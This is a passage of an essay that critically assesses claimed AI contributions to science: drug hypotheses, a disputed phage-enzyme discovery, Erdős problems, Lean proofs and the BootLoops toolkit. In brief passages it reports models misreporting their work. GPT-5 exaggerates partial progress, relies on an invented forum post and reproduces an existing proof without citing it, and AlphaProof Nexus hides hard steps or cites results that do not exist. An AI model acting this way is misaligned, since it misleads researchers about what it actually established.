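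KIRA6 is a laboratory chemical rather than an approved medicine, so calling this "repurposing" stretches the term. The result also doesn't show why the cells stopped growing. Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that KIRA6 strongly inhibits KIT, a growth-signal receptor found on many leukaemia cells. As with baricitinib, the drug might have worked for a reason other than the one proposed.

The researchers asked Co-Scientist about epigenetic changes in liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. These changes alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence. Experts selected three of Co-Scientist's 15 top hypotheses, each involving a different target. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring in organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a type of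 cancer.

Gottweis and colleagues call this an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease, but Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis. The literature supports him, at least on vorinostat's type of drug. Vorinostat blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and in 1999 Niki and colleagues reported that another drug that blocks them, trichostatin A, stops rat liver cells from turning into the kind that produce scar tissue. The connection was therefore not new, though testing vorinostat on human organoids was still worthwhile.

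In both tests, experts chose which of the system's ideas to take to the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the evidence therefore shows only that the system generated candidates that received support in expert-guided laboratory tests. To find out what Co-Scientist contributed to the leukaemia results, the researchers would also need to test drugs that the same oncologists chose without it.

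### What the published version changed

*Nature* published a revised version in May 2026, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues' *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026). Its most useful addition was a test of the leukaemia drugs on TK6, a line of non-leukaemic human blood cells. The table gives the concentration of KIRA6, in nanomoles per litre, that halved the growth of each cell type. A lower figure means the drug was more potent.

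| Cells | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1 (first version) or its variant KG-1a (revised) | 13 | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Not reported | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | Not reported | 180 |
| HL-60 | 817 | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | 517 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a leukaemia cells as against the control cells, TK6. But it was hardly more potent against NOMO-1 than against TK6. Halving the growth of HL-60 took about five times the dose that halved the growth of TK6, and MOLM-13 took nearly ten times that dose. A dose large enough to treat those last two leukaemias would probably harm healthy blood cells first. Readers of the paper's first version couldn't have known this, because it had no such control.

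The revised manuscript also reports on seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two in both. This is encouraging, but we can't tell how good the result is without comparing it to combinations chosen in some other way.

The account of the phage-tail case became shorter and less informative in revision. In the first version, Gottweis and colleagues described the page of background and the two papers, and said that the system could read all the earlier open-access literature. The main text of the revised manuscript says instead that Co-Scientist had "only minimal background information". It also states that the researchers had already made the discovery, but a caption in the published version says that experiments "subsequently verified" all of the system's hypotheses, which is wrong for this one.

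The published version also uses the word "novel" less often. For example, a heading about "potentially novel and impactful results" became "potentially impactful results". This could be a response to the criticism, but it is probably *Nature*'s editing, since the abstract still calls the hypotheses "demonstrably novel".

### The enzyme system in jumbo phages

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for a closer look.

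One agent found a gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in jumbo phages, which have very large genomes. The gene sits next to a series of short repeated sequences and a gene for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and said the agents had decided which leads to follow.

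Nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The fullest account is a *New York Times* article, republished in *The Irish Times* as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application covering them.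 He had also used Claude for years and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons. The *Times* reporters reviewed messages and figures that appear to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the ART system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that the company had acknowledged that earlier research identified the enzyme. The company's claim concerned the repeats beside the enzyme. Mestre says his group had found those too, more than a year before the announcement.

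Both sides may be right about who knew what. Mestre's group had not published its findings on the repeats, and the patent application probably doesn't describe them, since the group seems to have found them later. But some specialists already knew of the connection. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been discussing the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

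It is harder to tell whether Mestre's work influenced the search. He says jumbotrons are rare and their repeats are hard to distinguish from random sequences, so he doubts the agents could have found them so quickly unaided. The agents also used the 2022 viral RNA data that his group had analysed and discussed with Claude. But that data was public, and anyone looking for RNA from jumbo phages would have good reason to use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes an independent discovery somewhat more plausible. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, and NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

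Even if Claude found the system independently, the case has little to do with combining fields. The agents looked for a pattern in DNA and checked it against RNA measurements from the same kind of virus, which is ordinary work for a specialist in these enzymes. The case suggests, however, that agents can do such work much faster than a person.

### What a record of inputs needs

Most of these arguments would be easier to settle with a better record of what the systems received. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for complete provenance, a record of where the parts of a result came from. Developers, including Gottweis and colleagues, could record much of this automatically.

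The record should start with the exact prompt, every attached document and any notes the system kept from earlier sessions. The wording of the prompt matters because a question can hint at its answer, as in Penadés's case. In the enzyme case, Anthropic's scientists said they had given the agents five example enzymes, but according to The Irish Times they did not describe the precise prompts.

It should also list every page and dataset the system opened, with dates. Co-Scientist could read all the open-access literature, but we can infer little from that about which papers it used.

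Training data is harder to document, because a company may not be able to list everything a model learned from. It could at least state which version of the model it used, when the training data ended, and whether that data included users' conversations. Anthropic says Claude's training data did not. But in August 2025 it announced that it would train future models on conversations from consumer accounts whose users allowed it. Outsiders would therefore want to know which model ran the search and what kind of account Mestre had. An independent auditor could check this without making anyone's conversations public. Testing the model for memorised text, as the BrainBench researchers did, would be less reliable.

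The record should also include the failures, because a correct hypothesis is more impressive if it ranked first in a single run than if researchers chose it from fifty runs. The record should list the other suggestions with their rankings and show who selected what at each stage.

Finally, the people involved should write down and date what they already know before they run the AI system. Penadés's group could say precisely what it had found and when, which is why his case is easier to assess than most. In the enzyme case, asking a few specialists in reverse transcriptases before the announcement might have shown that they already knew about the biological system.

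With such a record, other researchers could repeat the work, leaving out one input at a time. They could run Co-Scientist on the phage question without the 2023 paper, using the original version of Gemini and blocking anything published later. If it still ranked the tails first, it would deserve more credit. For the enzymes, they could check whether the agent's software had measured the repeats before the agent wrote anything about an array. If it had, the pattern came from the DNA, though the model's earlier training might still have influenced which 20 genes the agents chose to examine.

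## Erdős problems: finding forgotten answers and writing new proofs

It is usually easier to find out who already had an answer in mathematics than in biology, because the answer is a proof and most proofs are in print, though people still have to find them. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions throughout them and in his letters, often offering a cash prize for a solution. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions at erdosproblems.com. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

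"Open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Nobody could read everything relevant to 1,200 problems, so some that were listed as open had been solved decades earlier.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, went further, writing in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he didn't know about.

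Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe the searches in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For each open problem, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and the same instructions to search the internet for a solution. GPT-5 found complete solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more. Its references were generally accurate, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

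Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. This is a fair criticism of Weil's post but not of the searches, because finding forgotten solutions saves mathematicians from repeating the work. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on a problem that turned out to have been solved already, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

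Each solution had already been published, so the solutions were undiscovered public knowledge only if that term includes forgotten papers. GPT-5 was retrieving answers rather than composing them, which would have meant combining published results into an answer that nobody had written down.

### How a 1984 paper hid an answer

Problem 515 concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative everywhere, such as polynomials and the exponential function. Erdős asked whether every entire function f that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive number λ. For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis is such a path, since the integral of e^(−λx) from zero to infinity is 1/λ. Polynomials can fail this condition, as f(z) = z does when λ = 1, since the integral of 1/x from one to infinity is infinite.

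GPT-5 found that the answer is yes from a 1984 paper by Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The paper studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. To connect this to Erdős's problem, a reader has to know that log|f| is subharmonic whenever f is entire. Setting F = λ log|f| then turns e^(−F) into 1/|f|^λ, the integrand in Erdős's problem.

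A keyword search would probably have missed this, because the paper and the problem use different words and the formula looks different. The result also applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, which log|f| takes where f is zero. The definition does allow it, and GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that show this.

The answer needs both the paper and the substitution, so one could call this composition. But the substitution is a standard fact in complex analysis, and GPT-5 later found the connection already noted on page 27 of a 256-page survey from 2018.

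GPT-5 did slightly more on Problem 750, which concerns sets of points in a network with no links among them. A 1982 paper had proved that certain networks always contain a large part that splits into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group is a set of the kind Erdős wanted, which gave a partial answer. This is composition, though GPT-5 added only one easy step to the 1982 result.

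A model can also seem to compose a new proof when it is recalling an existing one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, one of which relied on an invented forum post, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the whole result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was the same as his. It had probably learned the proof in training and reproduced it without citing the source, although GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper in a new session.

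### The first new solutions

Amateurs had the same trouble. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve Problem 333. A few hours later, someone else pointed out that Erdős himself had answered it in 1977. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, had been a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

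Barreto and Price did better with Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. A forum member with a good record of finding old solutions had looked for an earlier one and found none, which is good evidence that the proof was new.

In the same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new proofs and retrieved ones, and nobody had checked that all 700 were really open.

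### Nine statements proved in Lean

A second DeepMind team avoided one source of doubt by having its system write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus. A language model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises the draft. The full version also ranks drafts with Elo ratings, as Co-Scientist does with hypotheses.

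The team ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean. It proved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler version without the ranking later proved the same nine but cost more on the hardest problems.

In Problem 125, one set contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the other contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The system proved that they don't. Its proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ (243) and 4⁴ (256). The first set has nothing between 121 and 243, and the second has nothing between 85 and 256, so no sum falls between 206 and 243. Similar gaps at larger and larger scales thin out the sums.

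The count of nine overstates how many Erdős problems the system resolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine statements come from seven numbered problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Two others are still open because the system settled only some of their parts or a variant, and whether the last is resolved depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

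### Sixty-eight harder problems

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems are obscure and can be solved with small changes to known techniques. He therefore worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, to choose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

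Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

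These scores may understate the models' ability, since a model that found a correct argument still had to write it in Lean. They also come from one mathematician's choice of problems, and seven of the 68 concern the same kind of set.

One of the extra solutions shows that a model can succeed where specialists have failed, even without combining distant fields. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 is that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, this means that if more than n/2 pairs among n people shake hands, somebody shakes hands with at least two others. Mathematicians had proved many special cases.

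Astra's proof counts the ways to order the points and then mark a later point linked to the first. If the network has m links, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways. The proof shows that this number is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts the cases in which the points up to the marked one contain the tree, starting from the first point. If the network doesn't contain the tree, C is zero, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It uses only counting, so network specialists already had the tools they needed.

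### The unit distance problem

The best example of composition is the unit distance problem, which an internal OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat sheet that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n pairs when n is large, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit gives nearly 6n pairs, because most points have 12 partners: four that are five steps away along the grid lines, and eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other (since 3² + 4² = 5²).

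Still finer grids give more pairs per point, but that number grows very slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He predicted that for any positive ε, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ.

The extra partners in a fine grid come from factorisation. Each point (a, b) represents the complex number a + bi. Among these numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing between such factors gives different steps of the same length. Each additional prime that factors this way doubles the choices, but the primes get larger, so the grid needs many more points. The number of choices therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

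The model replaced these complex numbers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many factors. It used a 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that guarantees infinite towers of suitable fields. Higher up the tower, the same primes split into more factors, so the number of choices can grow with the number of points. To use invented figures, if a field of size d gave 2^d choices and needed n = 1,000^d points, each point would have about n^0.1 partners, however large d became.

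The real gain is much smaller. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin soon found an explicit arrangement with about n^1.014 pairs. The best proven upper limit is about n^(4/3). Ignoring constants, the extra factor of n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 2 × 10²¹, but any fixed gain in the exponent disproves the conjecture.

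Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called the construction intimidating. But *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces crucial ideas in the proof, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by Golod and Shafarevich and by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new step was applying these ideas successfully to points in the plane, which transferred methods from one branch of mathematics to another.

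Most specialists believed the conjecture was true, so they had little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. Some did try, according to József Solymosi, an expert on the problem quoted in The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*. After OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians quickly simplified and strengthened the proof. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. This suggests people had the necessary skills and mainly lacked a reason to combine them, much like the engineers and soil scientists in the pipe example.

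The model did better than eighty years of specialists on this problem, but we don't know how often it fails. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much guidance people gave. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Sellke and Sawhney checked the result, but that doesn't tell us how many other problems the model attempted.

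Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, had a similar history. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had worked on it for seven years. Price, who had dropped out of college, got a proof from a language model in 80 minutes, according to Vibration's *Un amateur résout en 80 minutes un problème mathématique* (2026). Lichtman judged the proof correct and found its approach interesting. Earlier researchers seem to have missed that approach, but this may be because people in their field didn't usually try it, rather than because it came from another field.

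### What a formal check settles

The largest test of formal checking so far came from outside the Erdős problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the Lean proof.

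They had checked that the standard Lean version stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Some of these checkers use different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. These checks are extremely strong evidence that the theorem is true.

It doesn't show why the theorem is true or which ideas in the proof are new. Alpöge says he released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Claude supplied the parts he hadn't mastered, this could be a much stronger case of a model exceeding a specialist than any Erdős problem, but specialists will have to understand the proof before they can judge that. The Clay Mathematics Institute,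 which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

A formal check also can't show that the formal statement matches the original problem. AlphaProof Nexus first proved a version of Problem 125 that used the wrong kind of density. Lean accepted the proof, and people had to notice the mismatch and correct the statement. The system then proved the corrected version too.

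A Lean proof may also assume other theorems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes two published results. Another version has 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mostly because it derives a deep result that the original 18-page proof could cite. Anyone who reports that Lean has verified a proof should therefore say what the proof assumes.

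Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the problem matters or was solved years ago. It would accept a new proof of Problem 397 just as it would a proof of a famous conjecture. Still, it can save experts from reading wrong proofs. When AlphaProof Nexus failed, it often moved the hard part into an unproved step or relied on "established" results that did not exist. A tired referee might have missed these errors in ordinary prose.

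### Why laboratory science is harder

Even within mathematics, the successes are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and the study of networks. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a more abstract branch. The models also didn't have to come up with the questions, because Erdős had already posed them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them.

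Checking ideas is also slow and expensive in laboratory science. AlphaProof Nexus could make up to 3,000 rounds of attempts on a problem, with Lean reporting errors throughout, whereas Robin's researchers tested 15 drugs on cells. A system that has one good idea in a thousand may therefore be useless in a clinic even if it is useful in mathematics.

Laboratory findings are also less certain than theorems. A valid argument from two theorems always gives a true conclusion, but one from two laboratory findings may not.

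In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, an immunologist describes giving GPT-5 Pro an unpublished figure from an experiment in which brief exposure to a modified sugar had made human immune cells more likely to become an inflammatory type. The model suggested that the sugar mainly disrupted the attachment of other sugars to proteins, rather than starving the cells of energy. It proposed adding mannose to restore the attachment. The laboratory had already done this successfully, but had described the result in a preprint that may have been available to the model. The model also suggested new experiments, including blocking the attachment directly with other drugs. These could test its explanation more independently, but someone would have to grow the cells and wait for the results.

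## BootLoops: carrying methods from physics and mathematics into other fields

When biologists compare two evolutionary trees, or officials grade health plans, they end with a calculation. It has a right answer even if the data behind it are doubtful, so these parts of empirical science are almost as easy to check as a proof. In the summer of 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard and visiting researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to look for quantities that one field was estimating but a method from another field could compute exactly.

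*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the open-source toolkit that came out of this work. Schwartz says none of its basic methods is new. They come from collider physics, number theory, statistics and numerical analysis. He argues that a language model can carry them between fields because it knows all of these subjects, whereas for many pairs of fields "there is hardly anyone who knows both". Such method transfer seems to be the most productive form of cross-field integration by AI so far, measured by number of manuscripts.

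### What the toolkit does

| Calculation | Usual practice | What BootLoops does | Uses outside particle physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman integrals | Evaluate them numerically, one point at a time | Finds a formula and checks it to at least 30 digits | Gravitational waves, cosmology |
| Bayesian evidence, which measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data | Estimate it by random sampling | Computes an exact fraction or proven bounds | Evolutionary trees, disputed authorship |
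| Searches over a finite set of cases | Use a shortcut or simulate | Covers every case, with a proof that it missed none | Medicare ratings, clinical trial designs |
| Long chains of arithmetic | Ignore the rounding errors | Carries a proven error bound through every step | The US ozone standard, population genetics |

The last row relies on ball arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval, stored as a midpoint and a radius, that is guaranteed to contain the true value. Schwartz illustrates it with a sequence that starts with 2 and −4. Each later term is 111 − 1130/x + 3000/(xy), where x is the latest term and y the one before it. The hundredth term is just above 6, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives 100 with no warning, because rounding errors grow about seventeenfold at each step. At the same precision, ball arithmetic gives an infinite radius, so the user knows not to trust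 the answer.

A person sets the target, and Claude, working as an agent, reads the toolkit's documentation, plans the calculation, runs the programs and reads their output. If no existing program can do a step, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the toolkit. The Feynman integrals alone required about a hundred new programs. The model itself doesn't change from one problem to the next, so any improvement is in the toolkit, which a different model could also use.

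Schwartz writes that the programs compute every number and that no result depends on the model's judgement. The second claim seems too strong, because Claude wrote most of the programs and helps choose which to use. He acknowledges that a bug could make a program skip part of a search and still report a complete list. His main precaution is to plant an answer in the data and check that the program finds it.

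### Thirty integrals

Schwartz began with his own field. Physicists use Feynman integrals to predict what happens when particles collide. These integrals get much harder as the diagrams that represent them gain loops.

The toolkit usually works out what the answer could look like instead of integrating directly. The diagram determines where the integral can become singular, which limits the functions that can occur in the formula. Claude writes down all the allowed functions with unknown coefficients. Symmetries and other constraints typically leave 100 to 1,000 unknowns, which the programs fix using values of the integral calculated to very high precision.

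Integer-relation programs identify constants by looking for whole numbers to multiply the given numbers by so that the results add up to zero. For example, given 1.6449340668… and π², such a program would find that six times the first number minus the second is zero, so the first number is π²/6.

Schwartz accepts a formula only if it agrees to at least 30 digits with a separate numerical calculation, at points not used to find it. This is extremely strong evidence, though he notes that it isn't a symbolic proof. He and Claude found formulas for 30 integrals this way. Fifteen were already in the literature, and all of them agree with the published results. He could find no earlier calculation of the other fifteen.

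Schwartz was well placed to judge this work. He had helped develop two of the methods, and NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that he had spent weeks coding results for one of his papers that Claude reproduced in about 20 minutes. The integrals show that the tools work, but he already knew that they mattered to particle physics.

### Reusing the tools

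Claude wrote one of the tools, Annihilator, for Feynman integrals. It finds the differential equation or recurrence that a function satisfies. Schwartz then used it without changes on evolutionary trees and on a problem about random walks.

In the random-walk problem, a particle hops around a cubic lattice at a different rate along each of the three axes, and Watson's integral determines its chance of returning to the start. G. N. Watson evaluated the equal-rates case in 1939, but nobody knew whether a similar formula existed for general rates. The usual candidates are products of two complete elliptic integrals, a well-studied type of function. Each elliptic integral satisfies a second-order differential equation, so the product satisfies one of order four. Schwartz reports that the simplest equation for Watson's integral has order five and, for general rates, doesn't factor into equations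 of lower order, so no formula of the expected kind can exist.

This would be a significant result, but the full paper, coauthored with mathematician Noam Elkies and theoretical physicist Thomas Grimm, was still in preparation in October. The proof uses creative telescoping, an established technique in computer algebra, so specialists in that field could have supplied the method.

### Thirty-six manuscripts

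Schwartz and Claude assembled about 400 candidate problems. They produced 36 manuscripts in three months, with 19 coauthors. Sources differ on the number of fields. The summary of *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), his account for Anthropic's website, mentions ecology, population genetics and "a dozen other fields", while NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports 18 in total. His technical paper doesn't give a number.

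For comparison, Smalheiser and colleagues counted only about 25 specific hypotheses from literature-based discovery. But a manuscript does not necessarily contain a discovery, and not all 36 BootLoops manuscripts transfer a method between fields. According to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, a summary of a *Science News* report, one project compiled a catalogue of stress and tone in more than 6,000 languages, over eight times the size of the largest earlier one. In another, an AI system checked the data and code behind 4,452 economics papers. These projects depend mainly on reading and coding quickly.

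Of the 400 problems, 36 (9 per cent) led to a manuscript. That is not a success rate, because other scientists have yet to judge most of the results.

### Medicare's star ratings

Private insurers cover many people on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, and the government rates their plans from one to five stars. *Evolutionary Clustering via Message Passing* (2019) explains that a plan's overall rating is a weighted average of its stars on individual measures, such as health screenings and customer service. A plan with at least four stars qualifies for a bonus. These bonuses came to more than $11.8 billion in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Do MA Star Ratings incentivize consistent quality performance?*

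Officials turn plans' scores on a measure into stars by dividing the scores into groups. The cut points between groups are supposed to make the scores within each group as similar as possible, which means minimizing the sum of the squared differences between each score and its group's average. The software uses a shortcut that may not find the best cut points.

An invented example shows how a common shortcut can fail. Four plans score 60, 64, 67 and 72, and we want two groups with the smallest total squared distance between each score and its group's average. The shortcut starts with each plan in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that adds least to this total. It first joins 64 and 67, then adds 60, leaving 72 alone, for a total of 24.7. Pairing 60 with 64, and 67 with 72, gives 20.5. The shortcut therefore puts the plan scoring 67 in the lower group, while the best division puts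 it in the upper group.

With 500 different scores and five groups, there are about 2.6 billion possible divisions. Dynamic programming finds the best one without calculating each total separately. Let E(n, k) be the smallest total for dividing the lowest n scores into k groups. If the top group starts just above the jth score, the best total is E(j, k − 1) plus the top group's contribution. The program tries every j and keeps the smallest result. It solves the problem for one group, then for two, and so on, reusing the earlier answers.

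In Schwartz's recalculation, 34 ratings crossed the bonus threshold, 16 upwards and 18 downwards. UA.News reports that using the exact cut points could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion over 2025–2027. That is roughly 3 per cent of the bonuses, if they stayed near their 2024 level. Since almost as many ratings rose above the threshold as fell below it, the saving must depend mostly on which plans moved and how many members they had, so a few large plans could account for much of it.

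Many people could have supplied the method, but Medicare's officials had little reason to ask them. Schwartz dates it to 1958, and *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem* (2026) describes an exact solution of this kind as known and bases its own version on work from 1965. Clustering specialists had also used the Medicare data. In 2019, *Evolutionary Clustering via Message Passing* tested a new clustering method on plans' scores for how reliably patients took their medicines, but its purpose was to follow groups of plans over time, not to check the official cut points.

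It is also unclear how much better the exact ratings would be. They follow the stated criterion more closely, but that criterion measures how similar the scores in a group are, not how well a plan cares for its members. A plan just below a cut point would still lose a bonus over a tiny difference. The researchers TechTarget describes were worried instead that plans struggle to keep four stars from year to year, although true quality should be fairly stable. A health economist might care more about that problem than about finding the exact minimum.

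### How long sunspots last

Another project applied survival analysis to sunspots. Medical researchers use survival analysis to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Leaving those patients out would bias the estimate, and so would treating the last day of the study as the day they died.

Sunspots pose the same problem because the Sun rotates. A group of spots can rotate out of view days before it dies out, so astronomers know only that it lasted at least until then. Suppose we watch ten groups from the day they form. Four die out on day 3, three rotate out of view on day 5, and three die out on day 8. We get an average lifetime of 5.1 days whether we leave out the three that rotated out of view or count them as lasting five days.

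Survival analysis uses data on each group for as long as we can see it. Six of the ten groups outlive day 3, so the estimated chance of surviving past that day is 60 per cent. It stays there until day 8, when all the groups still in view vanish. The average lifetime is the area under this curve, which is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.6, or 6 days. The method assumes that when a group goes out of sight is unrelated to how much longer it will last, which is reasonable when the Sun's rotation carries it out of view.

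Solar physicists have often described lifetimes by fitting a curve to them. *Solar Ephemeral Regions Hales and Joys laws* (2026), for example, tracks small magnetic regions on the Sun and finds that their lifetimes follow a lognormal distribution, similar to one reported for sunspots in 1964. The average lifetime was 16 hours, but the tracking procedure imposed a limit of five days. Limits like this are a good reason to consider survival analysis, although the effect here may be small because only about a fifth of the regions lasted at least a day.

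*Gamma-Ray Bursts and Optical Brightness* (2026) applies survival analysis to bursts of gamma rays, a transfer largely from one part of astronomy to another. A medical statistician could have suggested the technique, but solar physicists could also have found it within astronomy, where Eric Feigelson and Peter Nelson adapted it in 1985 for objects too faint to measure.

### Exact evidence for evolutionary trees

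The evolutionary-tree project carried methods between more distant fields. Biologists compare possible family trees by their Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the hypothesis's unknown quantities. Schwartz explains this with a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 10 tosses with probability 1/1,024. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is initially equally likely, the average probability of a particular sequence with 8 heads is 1/495. The data therefore favour a biased coin by about 2.1 to 1, which is weak evidence.

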